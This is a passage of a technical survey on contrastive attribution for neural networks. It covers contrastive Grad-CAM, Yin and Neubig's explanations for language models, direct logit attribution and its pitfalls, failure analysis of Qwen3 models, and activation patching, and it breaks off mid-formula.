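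In *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes?"*, Eriksson, Israelsson and Kallhauge (2025) repeated the second experiment on the bird images. Before any blurring, the second class's average share was 0.288.

| Regions kept | Ordinary Grad-CAM | Weighted Grad-CAM |
|---|---|---|
| In favour of the second class | 0.461 | 0.759 |
| Against the second class | 0.402 | 0.199 |

Keeping the regions in favour of a class should raise its share, and the weighted heatmap raised it far more than ordinary Grad-CAM did. The share should fall when the regions against the class are kept, but with ordinary Grad-CAM it rose, probably because both classes depended on much the same parts of the bird. In the original experiment, the share had similarly risen from 0.290 to 0.406 with ordinary Grad-CAM and to 0.776 with weighting. Filling the removed regions with black or the average colour, instead of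 blurring them, made little difference.

Other parts were harder to reproduce. Eriksson and colleagues found an error in the published equation for changing the pixels, and learned from Wang and Wang that the actual limit on the changes was three times the stated one. With these corrections, the weighted and max versions raised probability and accuracy, while the mean version and the single logit mainly raised the logit. The regions counting against a class were much larger than in the published heatmaps. Eriksson and colleagues also applied weighted Grad-CAM to a vision transformer, a network that splits an image into patches and mixes information between them. Most of these heatmaps made no sense, but a method that tracks the mixing worked better.

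Eriksson and colleagues also object to the tests. Both experiments judge an explanation by how strongly it affects the class's probability, and the weighted method is computed from that probability, so it would be surprising if it did not beat a method computed from the logit. The experiments show that the heatmaps track what they are supposed to and that a single logit is a poor guide to the choice between two similar classes, but they don't show that a person would recognize the highlighted regions as the difference between two birds.

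The advantage also shrinks when one class dominates. For bird images whose second class had a probability below 10%, keeping the regions that favoured the top class gave that class a share of 0.981 with ordinary Grad-CAM and 0.979 with weighting. Eriksson and colleagues suggest that the many unlikely classes cancel one another out, which leaves little to subtract. They also found that high logits tend to have larger gradients, so the top class's map dominates the result. This matters most when a model gives a wrong class a high probability, because an engineer would then want to compare that class with the correct one, even if the correct one had a very low probability. Naming the correct class as the foil avoids the cancellation.

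*Counterfactual-based Saliency Map* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) produces contrastive heatmaps by altering the image instead of subtracting gradients. In its user study, people felt more confident with these maps than with standard ones, but that does not show that they understood the model better. *DiffCAM* (Li, 2025) replaces the foil class with a reference group of actual images, which may even come from the same class as the image to be explained. It therefore contrasts inputs rather than two outputs.

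### Why this word rather than that one

A language model chooses among tens of thousands of tokens, so "Why this word?" is a broad question. Yin and Neubig (2022), in *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations*, give the example "Can you stop the dog from", which GPT-2, an early language model, continued with "barking". Gradient × input typically gives the highest score to the last word, "from". That word explains why the next one ends in "-ing", but not why the model chose "barking" over "crying" or "walking". The important word is "dog" when the foil is "crying" and "stop" when the foil is "walking".

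Yin and Neubig adapted three existing methods. Let q_P(x) and q_Q(x) be the model's scores for the fact and the foil, and let x_i be the list of numbers that represents the i-th input token. Each method gives that token one score:

- **Contrastive gradient norm:** ‖∇_{x_i}(q_P(x) − q_Q(x))‖₁
- **Contrastive gradient × input:** ∇_{x_i}(q_P(x) − q_Q(x)) · x_i
- **Contrastive erasure:** (q_P(x) − q_P(x₋ᵢ)) − (q_Q(x) − q_Q(x₋ᵢ)), where x₋ᵢ is the input with x_i set to zero

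The gradient norm adds up the absolute values of the gradient's entries, so it shows how sensitive the choice is to a token but not which of the two words the token favours. Taking absolute values also makes the norm non-linear in the output, so subtracting the foil's norm from the fact's would not give the norm of the difference's gradient. Gradient × input and erasure do show which word a token favours. Erasure measures the actual change in the scores, which gradients only estimate, but it requires a separate run of the model for every token. In the occupation classifier, the two methods give identical results because the formulas are linear.

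All three methods can score only tokens that are in the text. If the biography were a paragraph instead of a list of four clues, none of them could score the missing hospital, because it would have no token.

The methods also work for translation. The English word "your" can become the formal "votre" or the familiar "ton" in French. In one of Yin and Neubig's examples, the ordinary explanation for "votre" highlighted only English words, which cannot explain the choice between the two. The contrastive explanation, for "votre" rather than "ton", also highlighted "Vous" and "pouvez", the formal words already in the French sentence.

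### Checking the explanations against grammar

To test the methods more systematically, Yin and Neubig used BLiMP, a collection of sentence pairs in which one sentence is grammatical and the other is not. One pair consists of "Many teenagers were helping themselves" and the same sentence ending in "herself". The word "teenagers" determines which pronoun is correct, so a good explanation of why a model predicts "themselves" rather than "herself" should rank "teenagers" highly. They wrote rules to find the deciding word in eleven sets of such pairs, including some that test subject-verb agreement.

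One of their measures was the mean reciprocal rank. An explanation scores 1 if it ranks a deciding word first, 1/2 if it ranks one second, and so on. Averaging the published results for GPT-2 over the eleven sets gives:

| Method | Ordinary | Contrastive |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm | 0.58 | 0.61 |
| Gradient × input | 0.60 | 0.66 |
| Erasure | 0.60 | 0.65 |

Random scores average 0.57 because most of the sentences are so short that a random guess often comes close. The contrastive versions are modestly better on average.

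Results for individual sets of sentences varied widely around the average. Where a pronoun must match someone's gender, contrastive erasure raised the score from 0.76 to 0.96, and contrastive gradient × input raised it from 0.47 to 0.79. But in one set of sentences such as "Craig explored that grocery store", where "that" rules out "stores", contrastive gradient × input lowered the score from 0.98 to 0.60. Contrastive gradient × input did worse than the ordinary version in the four sets where the deciding word usually comes immediately before the prediction, and better in the other seven. The ordinary version tends to favour the preceding word whatever the question, so its success in those four sets may be partly luck. Yin and Neubig likewise found that, for most methods, the gains from contrast increased with the distance between the deciding word and the prediction.

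Ferrando, Gállego and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions*, repeated the test with several sizes of GPT-2 and two other families of language models. They dropped two of the sentence sets because many sentences in them contain a second clue. In "Many people have hidden away", for example, either "many" or "people" could lead the model to use "have". They also rejected one of Yin and Neubig's other measures, which adds up the scores of the deciding words, because it favours the gradient norm simply for never giving negative scores. Their own method, which divides the logit difference layer by layer, consistently matched the grammar better than contrastive gradients and erasure did. In a sentence where "report" should determine the choice of "has" over "have", the three older methods missed that word and disagreed with one another.

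This test assumes that a model follows the grammatical rule. If a model has learned a shortcut instead, a faithful explanation would highlight the shortcut and score badly. Agreement with the rule is therefore evidence that an explanation is plausible, but only indirect evidence that it is faithful.

### Can people predict the model better?

Yin and Neubig also tested simulatability with ten graduate students in machine learning. Each student saw the beginning of a sentence and two possible next words, such as "has" and "have" or "black" and "green", and guessed which one GPT-2 had scored higher. Some guessed without help, while others saw the important words highlighted. GPT-2 had scored the true next word higher in half of the examples, so students could not do well just by picking the word that fit better. The study collected 4,000 judgements.

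| Explanation | Correct guesses | Correct when GPT-2 was wrong | Rated useful |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.4% | 48.3% | – |
| Gradient × input | 64.0% | 49.8% | 62.1% |
| Contrastive gradient × input | 65.6% | 52.3% | 63.9% |
| Erasure | 63.1% | 47.3% | 46.5% |
| Contrastive erasure | 64.6% | 52.3% | 64.9% |

Contrast raised students' accuracy by 1.6 percentage points for gradient × input and 1.5 for erasure. If the judgements were divided evenly, each row represents about 800, so each gain amounts to 12 or 13 extra correct guesses, too few for a simple comparison to distinguish from chance. Using a statistical model that allows for differences between students and between word pairs, Yin and Neubig estimated the effect at 1.5 points with a p-value of 0.050, the usual threshold for significance. Students given the best explanation were only about four points more accurate than those who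 had none.

The students rated contrastive erasure useful 64.9% of the time, compared with 46.5% for ordinary erasure, although it made them only slightly better at predicting the model's output. When GPT-2 was wrong, which is when someone debugging a model most needs an explanation, students with contrastive explanations predicted its output correctly 52.3% of the time, barely above the 50% expected by chance.

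The students also saw an explanation of the choice they had to guess. Other researchers have warned that such explanations can reveal the answer, but Yin and Neubig thought this less likely with highlighted words.

### Foils that share an explanation

A vocabulary of tens of thousands of tokens contains too many possible foils for anyone to examine them all, so Yin and Neubig looked for groups of foils with similar explanations. They took the ten most frequent words in each major part of speech as facts and the 10,000 most frequent tokens as foils. For each fact, they collected 500 sentences, computed the contrastive explanation for every foil in every sentence, and clustered the foils by their explanations.

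Many of the groups correspond to grammatical distinctions. When the fact is "he", one group consists of "she", "her", "herself" and "hers". When it is "page", one group contains plural nouns, including "tabs", "doors" and "teeth". When it is "man", one contains nouns for lifeless things, such as "ship", "acid" and "sugar". Similarity of meaning alone would not produce these groups. The words that GPT-2 represents most similarly to "fruit", for instance, are mostly foods, both singular and plural.

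For "black", one group contains other colours and another contains words such as "Asian" and "Italian", which suggests that GPT-2 uses different evidence for the two senses of the word. In a sentence about general relativity, the word "relativity" helped GPT-2 favour "black" over other colours, presumably because the text was about to mention black holes. The explanations also helped account for some of GPT-2's mistakes. When it chose a pronoun of the wrong gender, a gender-neutral name or a word of the opposite gender earlier in the text had often influenced the choice.

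Some groups are less coherent. For the fact "back", one group mixes very common words such as "the", "to", "it" and "not". Yin and Neubig present selected groups and do not measure how often a group matches a recognizable distinction. Still, the result resembles the one for the bull mastiff, where most of the 999 foils led to the same heatmap. There may be far fewer different answers to "Why P rather than Q?" than possible foils.

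### Results on newer models

The grammar test could not show whether the methods are faithful, so *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods* (Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh, 2024) introduces a different test for Gemma-2b, a later model with two billion parameters. An attribution method ranks the words in a text by their importance to the model's choice between its label and the runner-up. A second language model then replaces the top 10% of the words, trying to change the label to the runner-up. If the label does not change, it replaces the top 20%, and so on up to 50%. The fewer words it has to replace, the better the method has identified what the model relies on.

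Using a second model keeps the texts natural. When Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh replaced the important words with a placeholder instead, more than 90% of the texts were highly unusual inputs for an instruction-tuned Gemma model. Unusual inputs are also a problem for erasure as an attribution method, because the gap may change a model's output for reasons that have little to do with the missing word.

The table shows the average percentage of words replaced in short film reviews, using one of the three editing models.

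| Contrastive method | Gemma fine-tuned for the task | Instruction-tuned Gemma |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm | 33.5% | 41.4% |
| Erasure | 35.5% | 40.8% |
| Gradient × input | 40.5% | 42.9% |
| Random choice | 44.6% | 44.8% |

For the model fine-tuned to classify reviews, the gradient norm was clearly better than chance. Yin and Neubig had left that method out of their user study, partly because it matched the grammar less well. For the instruction-tuned model, which is closer to how people now use language models, every method was only a few points better than chance. On news articles with four possible topics, no method consistently beat chance for that model. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh tested only contrastive versions, so their results show how faithful those versions are, but not whether the contrast improved faithfulness.

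They also tested two more elaborate methods, integrated gradients and KernelSHAP, which did about as well as random choice on the fine-tuned model. This may be partly because they rescaled the fact's map and the foil's map to the same overall size before subtracting, so equal contributions to the two scores no longer cancel. In the comparison of "dentist" with "accountant", this rescaling would give the degree 1.55 points and the teeth 0.82, although each contributes 3 to the logit difference.

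Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, applied the idea to real failures of newer open models, mainly from the Qwen3 family, on tests of mathematics, programming, following instructions and using software tools. The fact was the first wrong token, and the foil was a replacement that would have led to a correct answer. They found a usable pair of tokens for only 17% to 41% of the failures, depending on the test. On three of the four tests, this was mainly because they could not find a foil.

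The explanations were often informative when there was a foil. For example, one prompt asked for a travel itinerary in the style of Shakespeare without any commas, and the smallest Qwen3 model wrote a comma where "and" would have been acceptable. The attribution showed that the word "commas" in the instructions had not counted against the comma, though it did in a larger model. Across the instruction-following failures, the instructions counted more strongly in favour of the correct token as the models got larger.

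Tan and colleagues obtained these results by applying a form of layer-wise relevance propagation to the logit difference. The plain gradient was less reliable. In the same example, it gave the most weight to words such as "Japan" and "Shakespearean". In a sample of 60 failures, they masked the highest-ranked tokens one after another until the model no longer scored the wrong token above the correct one. This took 1.7 masked tokens on average with relevance propagation, which always succeeded, and 3.7 with the gradient, which succeeded in 96.7% of cases.

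The choice of foil had a limited effect on the explanation. Tan and colleagues tried three other foils for each of 12 failures, and on average about 7.5 of the ten most important tokens stayed the same. This fits Yin and Neubig's finding that similar foils tend to share an explanation, although 12 cases is a small sample.

Mathematical errors were the hardest to explain. In one case, a model calculating 1.0175 to the power of 20 wrote approximately 1.4, then chose 0 as the next digit instead of 1. The mistake arose in the calculation, and no ranking of the words and numbers in the prompt can show where it went wrong.

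## Dividing the logit difference among parts of the network

Researchers can also divide the logit difference among a network's internal parts. It is easiest to start with the last hidden state, h, because the model computes each logit directly from it, multiplying the entries of h by that output's weights and adding the results. The logit difference is therefore u·h, where u, the contrast direction, is the fact's output weight vector minus the foil's.

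### Keeping only what separates the fact from the foil

In *Contrastive Explanations for Model Interpretability* (2021), Jacovi, Swayamdipta and colleagues discard everything in h that supports both outputs equally. They do this by projecting h onto u:

C(h) = ((u·h) / (u·u)) u

Any part of h at right angles to u adds the same amount to both logits, so removing it leaves the logit difference unchanged, although the two logits may change. In the occupation classifier, we can treat the four clues as h. For "dentist" rather than "surgeon", projecting the biography (1, 1, 1, 0) onto u gives about (0, 0.092, −0.077, −0.031). The first entry, the degree, becomes 0 because it adds equally to both scores. The dentist score falls from 5.5 to 0.24 and the surgeon score from 5.0 to −0.26, but the difference is still 0.5.

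The projected state is always u multiplied by a single number, so on its own it contains no more information than the logit difference. To find reasons, Jacovi and colleagues remove something from the input or from h and measure how the choice between fact and foil shifts:

δ = p_P / (p_P + p_Q) − q_P / (q_P + q_Q)

Here p is the model's probabilities before the removal and q its probabilities after. The measure ignores all other classes and lies between −1 and 1. Removing the mention of teeth gives a δ of 0.55 when the foil is "surgeon" but only 0.03 when it is "accountant". The teeth contribute 3 points to both logit differences, but "dentist" leads "accountant" by so much that losing 3 points hardly changes their relative probabilities. The measure therefore shows how far a feature decides a contrast, rather than how much it contributes to the logit difference. Both ratios depend only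 on the logit difference, so δ is the same whether or not a researcher projects h first.

Jacovi and colleagues remove words by masking them. To remove a concept such as gender, they train a linear classifier to detect it in h, delete the direction the classifier uses, and repeat until no linear classifier can detect the concept.

### What the measure found

The first task was natural language inference, in which a model decides whether a premise entails a hypothesis, contradicts it or is neutral towards it. Jacovi and colleagues first planted a clue in the data by starting every hypothesis with "Indeed" if the correct label was entailment and with "Though" otherwise. The model they trained on this data learned to exploit the clue. The added word should therefore matter when entailment is the fact or the foil, but not when the choice is between contradiction and neutral. Across three such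 models, each with a different marked label, the top-ranked word fitted this pattern in 96.1% to 98.5% of 1,000 examples. This is stronger evidence of faithfulness than the grammar test of Yin and Neubig, who had to assume that the model followed the rule.

The researchers then examined a model trained on ordinary data. Earlier work had shown that such models tend to answer "entailment" when all the main words of the hypothesis also occur in the premise. Removing this overlap concept gave a δ of 0.433 for entailment rather than neutral, but only 0.006 for entailment rather than contradiction. A single importance score for "entailment" could not have shown that the overlap mattered when the alternative was neutral but hardly at all when it was contradiction.

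The second task was to predict a person's profession from a biography, with 27 professions to choose from. The model was right 87.5% of the time. Removing gender from h had the largest effects on pairs of similar professions with different shares of men in the data:

| Contrast | δ | Share of men in each profession |
|---|---|---|
| Paralegal rather than attorney | 0.804 | 9% and 62% |
| Professor rather than teacher | 0.225 | 55% and 41% |
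| Accountant rather than psychologist | 0.108 | 63% and 37% |
| Nurse rather than physician | 0.084 | 9% and 47% |

Masking only names and pronouns had a much smaller effect. When the model had answered "paralegal", δ averaged 0.105 against "attorney", 0.012 against "accountant" and 0.0002 against "composer". The gap between 0.804 and 0.105 has at least two possible explanations, which the experiment does not separate. Other words in a biography may reveal gender, or deleting the gender directions may also delete information about the person's work.

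Jacovi and colleagues also replaced h with its projection C(h), with no other change, and measured how far all the model's probabilities moved. For "attorney", the change was 2.195 when the foil was "paralegal" and 0.528 when it was "DJ". An example from the occupation classifier shows why a similar foil causes more disruption. Projecting onto the direction for "dentist" rather than "surgeon" discards the evidence against "accountant", whose probability rises from 0.1% to 33%, and the total change is 2.05 by the same measure. Projecting onto the direction for "dentist" rather than "accountant" retains enough evidence to keep "dentist" well ahead of both rivals, and the change is 0.72.

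All these results concern a linear operation on the last layer, so earlier layers may have used a concept even if deleting it from h changes nothing. Negation, a common shortcut to the answer "contradiction", was one such case. Deleting it from h gave inconclusive results, so the researchers rewrote 180 hypotheses by hand, changing "The street is crowded", for example, to "The street is not empty". This shifted the model towards "contradiction", more strongly against entailment (0.195) than against neutral (0.051). Even when the projection works, it cannot show how the earlier layers produced h.

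### Direct logit attribution

Language models today are mostly transformers, whose structure makes it possible to look further back. Each layer of a transformer contains attention heads, which bring in information from earlier positions in the text, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes each position separately. Every one of these components adds its output to a running total called the residual stream. The final state is therefore the sum of the initial word representation and everything the components added, and the logit difference is a sum too:

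s_P − s_Q = u·c₁ + u·c₂ + u·c₃ + …

Each c is one component's output. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) uses "direct logit attribution" for a component's share of a single logit and "direct logit difference attribution" for its share of the difference between two logits.

Suppose a small network has three components whose contributions add up to the dentist and surgeon scores:

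| Component | Adds to P | Adds to Q | Adds to the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4.0 | 4.0 | 0 |
| B | 1.5 | −0.5 | 2.0 |
| C | 0 | 1.5 | −1.5 |
| Total | 5.5 | 5.0 | 0.5 |

An attribution of P's logit alone would rank A first and give C a score of zero. For the question "Why P rather than Q?", A is irrelevant, B is the reason for the fact and C is the main reason for the foil. B also lowers Q's logit, so it contributes more to the difference than the 1.5 points it adds to P.

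*Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models* (2026) applies this method to a model that places digits in a grid, and finds attention heads that each track a few rows or columns. When a column already contains a digit, the head that tracks that column lowers the digit's logit throughout the column and slightly raises it in neighbouring columns.

### When normalization does not stay fixed

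The sum above is exact only if we hold the normalization scale fixed. Before computing the logits, a transformer divides the final state by a measure of its overall size. That size depends on all the components together, so removing one rescales the contributions of the rest. Direct logit attribution ignores this rescaling and uses the scale from the original run.

Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, measured the resulting error in the smallest GPT-2 model. They subtracted each attention head's output from the final state, recomputed the normalization, and compared the change in the correct token's logit with the head's attribution. The two differed by 49% of the average effect. They then retrained the model to work without normalization, which eliminated the error but slightly reduced accuracy.

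Taking a difference of logits should reduce one part of this error. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) derive the change in a logit after a researcher replaces a head's output:

Δlogit = (S/S′ − 1) · logit + (S/S′) · ΔDE

S and S′ are the normalization scales before and after the replacement, and ΔDE is the change in the head's direct contribution. Subtracting the formula for Q from the formula for P gives a formula of the same form for the logit difference. If replacing B's output made S/S′ equal to 1.02, the first term would add 0.11 to P's logit of 5.5, but only 0.01 to the difference of 0.5. Baroni and colleagues measured single logits, so their 49% may overstate the error in the difference when the two logits are close.

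Some neurons make a model more or less confident mainly by stretching or shrinking its logits together. This can change how far one output leads another without changing which is ahead. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (2024) warns that direct logit attribution can easily overlook these neurons. *IG-Lens* (2026) accounts for normalization and the softmax, and its shares add up exactly to the change in an output's probability. But that probability depends on every possible output, so the shares do not isolate the comparison with a single foil.

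### Indirect effects and cancellation

A component can also influence the output by supplying information that later components use. In the example, B might add its 2 points only because A detected that the text is about medicine, but the attribution would still assign A zero points.

The opposite error occurs when a component contributes a lot directly but removing it changes little. Rushing and Nanda found that when they replaced one attention head's output with its output on unrelated text, later components often compensated. For example, if a head adds 0.5 to the correct token's logit, but replacing its output lowers that logit by only 0.2, the rest of the network has made up the other 0.3. They observed this self-repair in several families of models and estimated that changes in the normalization scale might account for about 30% of it. The amount varied greatly from token to token,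 and sometimes the model did better without the head. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports similar compensation after whole attention layers are removed. A head can therefore be part of why P outscored Q on this run, even though P would have won without it.

Direct and total effects can also differ in large models. *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (2023) examined the 45 components that matter most when DeepMind's Chinchilla model answers multiple-choice questions. Total effects followed direct ones "only somewhat", and the two components with the largest direct effects had much smaller total effects.

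Components may also cancel one another. *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution* (Janiak, Rager and colleagues, 2023) describes a four-layer model in which six heads in the third layer remove most of what one head in the first layer adds. The model completed the prompt "It's in the cupboard, either on the top or on the" with "bottom" rather than "top". Direct logit attribution gave the first-layer head a large share of the logit difference between the two words. But the head's share stayed the same when the researchers fed it unrelated text, so the share did not depend on the prompt. The head's output happened to point towards "bottom", and the later heads removed most of it. The attribution already compared "bottom" with a foil, "top", so naming a foil does not solve the problem. Janiak and colleagues advise testing varied prompts and also using activation patching, which copies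 internal states from one run into another.

Some attributions are still right despite these failures. *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* (2023) studied a task in which GPT-2 has to complete a year with a later one. It repeated its direct readings with a patching method, and the results differed only in size. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026) passes a single logit's score back to the components. Its ranking of 1,024 attention heads in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model had a correlation of only 0.39 with the ranking from activation patching, but most of the disagreement concerned about 900 heads that had almost no effect. The method also misses heads that suppress an output, such as C's counterpart for P, because it follows only what supports a single logit.

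### Tracing contributions back to words

Ferrando and colleagues connect these internal contributions to the words of the prompt. An attention head's output is a weighted sum of transformed states from the current and earlier positions, so its share of the logit difference splits into one share per position. The simplest version of their method adds up each position's shares over all layers and credits the total to the word at that position.

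By the middle of the network, however, the state at one position contains information from several words. The fuller version, ALTI-Logit, estimates this mixing. Suppose two intermediate states contribute 10 and 4 points to a logit, and the word "upon" makes up half of the first state and a quarter of the second. "Upon" then gets 10 × ½ + 4 × ¼ = 6 points. For a contrastive explanation, the program subtracts a word's points for the foil from its points for the fact. Accounting for this mixing helped most when the deciding word was far from the prediction, as in sentences where another noun stands between a verb and its subject.

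The layer-by-layer results also suggest how some choices arise. In "After Lee and Evelyn went to the lake, Lee gave a grape to", the model should answer "Evelyn" rather than "Lee". For sentences like this, Ferrando and colleagues found that some heads in the last layers of the smallest GPT-2 use the correct name to raise its logit relative to the other name's, while others use it to lower its logit relative to the other name's. Earlier research had identified the same heads through interventions. When the largest GPT-2 chose an ungrammatical word, the words that should have determined the choice had usually contributed less than they did when it chose correctly.

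Individual parts of the MLPs also had recognizable roles. One consistently favoured singular nouns over plural ones after "this" or "that", as in "William described this movie", and another favoured plural nouns after "these" or "those".

ALTI-Logit does not trace the MLPs' contributions back to words, so the word scores may not add up to the full logit difference. It also assumes that each state is a simple weighted mixture of the states below it. The *Primer* notes that researchers have criticized this kind of assumption as too simplistic. Ferrando and colleagues made no interventions, and they recommend the method as a debugging tool to use alongside others.

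### Real failures and the rule for accepting a foil

Most of these studies used short, carefully constructed sentences. Tan and colleagues instead collected 926 failures on four standard benchmarks. Qwen3-0.6B produced the failures on three of them, and the 4-billion-parameter version produced those on GAIA2.

| Benchmark | Task | Failures | Accepted for analysis | Average input tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
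| IFEval | Following instructions | 265 | 20.8% | 54 |
| GAIA2 | Using tools over many steps | 300 | 17.0% | 12,374 |
| MATH | Mathematics | 91 | 40.7% | 116 |
| EvalPlus | Programming | 270 | 19.6% | 169 |

The fact was the first wrong token in each answer. Four language models independently proposed candidates, and people checked the cases where at least two models agreed. The foil was the highest-ranked alternative that would repair the answer. The researchers looked for it among the model's own ten most likely tokens, then among a larger model's top ten, and failing that, chose one by hand. They accepted a foil only if the model could continue from it to a correct answer. The wrong token's logit also had to exceed the foil's by more than 1, which makes the wrong token at least 2.7 times as probable.

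On IFEval and GAIA2, the repair rule alone excluded about two thirds of the failures. On EvalPlus, the researchers could not identify a first wrong token in 43% of cases. The rule gives each explanation a clear practical meaning, since the foil would have fixed the answer. But it selects only failures that one token can fix, so the results may not apply to mistakes that build up over many steps. Tan and colleagues suggest comparing whole phrases or reasoning steps for those mistakes.

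For each accepted pair, AttnLRP, a form of layer-wise relevance propagation designed for transformers, passes the logit difference backwards through the network. At each stage, it replaces the network's non-linear operations with local linear approximations and divides the score among the states that fed into them. Unlike direct logit attribution, it credits states for their indirect effects. Each state receives a relevance score, which is positive if the state favours the wrong token and negative if it favours the foil.

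A heatmap of the input words shows how much relevance each word receives. An attribution graph also shows how that relevance passes through the network. Its nodes are the hidden states at each layer and position, and its edges show how much relevance passes between them. The researchers prune the weakest edges and keep only the states that lead to the final prediction.

### What the failures looked like

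On every benchmark except MATH, the heatmap alone suggested a reason for most failures. The most common pattern was too little weight on relevant words, as in the itinerary where the model used commas despite an instruction not to. The next most common was too much weight on irrelevant words. In one programming task, a function had to list the even digits between a and b, regardless of which was larger. The model began its loop with "range(a" instead of "range(min", which fails when a is larger than b. It had given a lot of weight to an earlier "(a" in the function's definition, while an 8-billion-parameter model gave that token much less.

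Sometimes only the graph helped. One prompt asked for two brand names in double angle brackets, but told the model to repeat the request first. After repeating it, the model should have started its answer with an opening bracket. Instead it wrote "First", the next word of the prompt, which led the bracket by 5.25 logits. The heatmap showed strong evidence for both tokens. In the graph, the evidence for the bracket more than doubled at layer 16 and overtook the evidence for "First", but "First" gained more in the later layers. The graph shows where the wrong answer won, but not why those later layers favoured copying.

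For MATH, the graphs left a substantial share of the failures unexplained. Tan and colleagues attribute this to the size of their nodes, each of which combines all the numbers in a hidden state, and suggest that explaining arithmetic errors may require tracing individual neurons. In one mathematical failure, most of the relevance came from the marker at the beginning of the text and very little from the reasoning steps. Tan and colleagues interpret this as a bias inside the model, but transformers often attend heavily to that marker whatever the text contains.

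The classification also depends on human judgement, because an attribution score does not show how much weight a word should have had. Two annotators judged whether the heatmap or graph explained each failure. Before discussing their criteria, they agreed in only 47% to 71% of cases, depending on the benchmark. After the discussion, agreement rose to 88% on EvalPlus, the only benchmark for which the researchers report a later figure. The samples were also small. The statistical analysis of IFEval, MATH and EvalPlus covers only 57 cases, although the acceptance rates imply that about 145 were usable.

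That analysis did not find distinct types of failure in the shapes of the graphs. The largest changes in relevance usually came between layers 20 and 26 of 28, and Tan and colleagues suggest aiming corrections at the last six to eight layers, though they did not test this. Average relevance grows steadily through the network, from 0.66 at the input to 18.85 at the last layer, so the largest changes would tend to come late in any case.

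### The same contrast in other models

A fixed pair of tokens also lets researchers ask the same contrastive question about several models. Tan and colleagues gave the IFEval cases to Qwen3 models with 1.7 billion and 4 billion parameters. Most logit differences moved towards the correct token. When a larger model corrected the mistake, the instructions, the task description and the answer so far all favoured the correct token on balance. When the mistake remained, the scores barely changed with size.

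The researchers take this as evidence that larger models improve for the right reasons. But part of the result was to be expected, because they chose cases that the smallest model got wrong, so another model was likely to do better. The relevance scores also divide up the logit difference, so they must become more negative overall when that difference does. The growing influence of the instructions is more informative, because the instructions went from slightly favouring the mistake, or having no effect, to opposing it.

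They also followed one model, Olmo-3-7B-Think, through its later training. They collected its failures after 1,000 steps of supervised fine-tuning (training on example answers) and repeated the same contrasts at 12 later checkpoints from the three training stages. The wrong tokens' lead shrank steadily. Attribution changed most sharply between steps 1,000 and 2,000 and between steps 8,000 and 10,000, mostly because the task description and the words already written stopped contributing to the wrong token's lead. Training on pairs of better and worse answers pushed the scores further in the same direction, while the final stage, reinforcement learning, changed them less. That stage mainly targets multi-step reasoning, and earlier training had already corrected many of these failures.

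### Do these methods explain a mechanism?

A list of contributions to a logit difference is contrastive because anything that adds the same amount to both logits cancels out. The list is still an attribution, so an engineer who learns that B contributed 2 points knows where to look, but not what B responded to or what it would have done with a different prompt.

A positive contribution to the logit difference is not enough to meet Lipton's difference condition, which also requires that a corresponding cause of the foil be missing. Ferrando and colleagues come close to meeting it when they describe a part of an MLP that favours "movie" over "movies" after "this". We know when this part acts and which contrast it affects, so we can say that the model chose the singular partly because the text contained "this" and not "these". The heads that track columns in the digit grid allow a similar explanation.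 Most nodes in an attribution graph have no such description.

Tan and colleagues compared two models and found that the word "commas" counted against a comma in the larger model but not in the smaller one. This helps explain why only the larger model followed the instruction, but it doesn't show how that model connected the word to the punctuation mark.

The early head that Janiak and colleagues studied favoured "bottom" over "top" by the same amount whatever text it received, so its contribution cannot explain why the prompt about the cupboard led to "bottom". The attribution for that prompt did not show that the head's preference was constant. The researchers discovered this only by running the head on other text.

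## Comparing internal states across paired inputs

Activation patching is a standard procedure for comparing runs on different texts, the kind of comparison Janiak and colleagues made with their early head. A researcher runs a model on two prompts, copies one internal state from the first run into the second, and checks how far the output moves towards the answer from the first run.

### Activation patching

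Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, illustrate the method with two landmarks. The clean prompt is "The Eiffel Tower is in", and its answer is "Paris". The corrupted prompt is "The Colosseum is in", and its answer is "Rome". The procedure has four steps:

1. Run the model on the clean prompt and save its internal states.
2. Run it on the corrupted prompt and record the output.
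3. Run it on the corrupted prompt again, but replace one state, such as the output of one attention head, with the saved version. The later layers then compute as usual.
4. Repeat step 3 for every other state of interest.

The metric is usually the logit difference (LD), here the logit of "Paris" minus the logit of "Rome". The share that a patch restores is

(LD patched − LD corrupted) / (LD clean − LD corrupted)

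Suppose the difference is 3 on the clean prompt, −2 on the corrupted prompt and 1.5 after the patch. The patch moves the difference by 3.5 of the possible 5 points, so it restores 70%. Patching a head that has the same output on both prompts restores nothing, even if that head has a large share in a direct logit attribution.

The shares of different states need not add up to 100%, because a later state contains the results of earlier ones. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, imagine a circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a later neuron responds to the two words together. If we copy the neuron's state into a run on random words, the model outputs "Prize". Copying only the head's output has no effect, because "Peace" is missing from that run.

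Copying clean states into a corrupted run is called denoising, and it tests whether those states are enough to restore the correct answer. Noising copies corrupted states into a clean run to see which patches break the answer, which shows whether the answer depends on the states they replace. In the Nobel example, noising finds every part of the circuit because the answer depends on all of them. But if either of two heads could supply the answer alone, noising them one at a time would miss both, while denoising would find both because either one is enough to restore the answer.

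The two prompts also have to line up token by token. *Spontaneous Context Restoration* (2026), which examines how models cope with damaged prompts, uses patching only for damage that leaves the number of tokens unchanged. If a word is missing, the later positions no longer correspond.

### Attribution patching

Activation patching requires a separate run for every state. Nanda, in *Attribution Patching*, estimates all the results at once with a gradient:

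change in LD ≈ (a_clean − a_corrupted) · ∇LD

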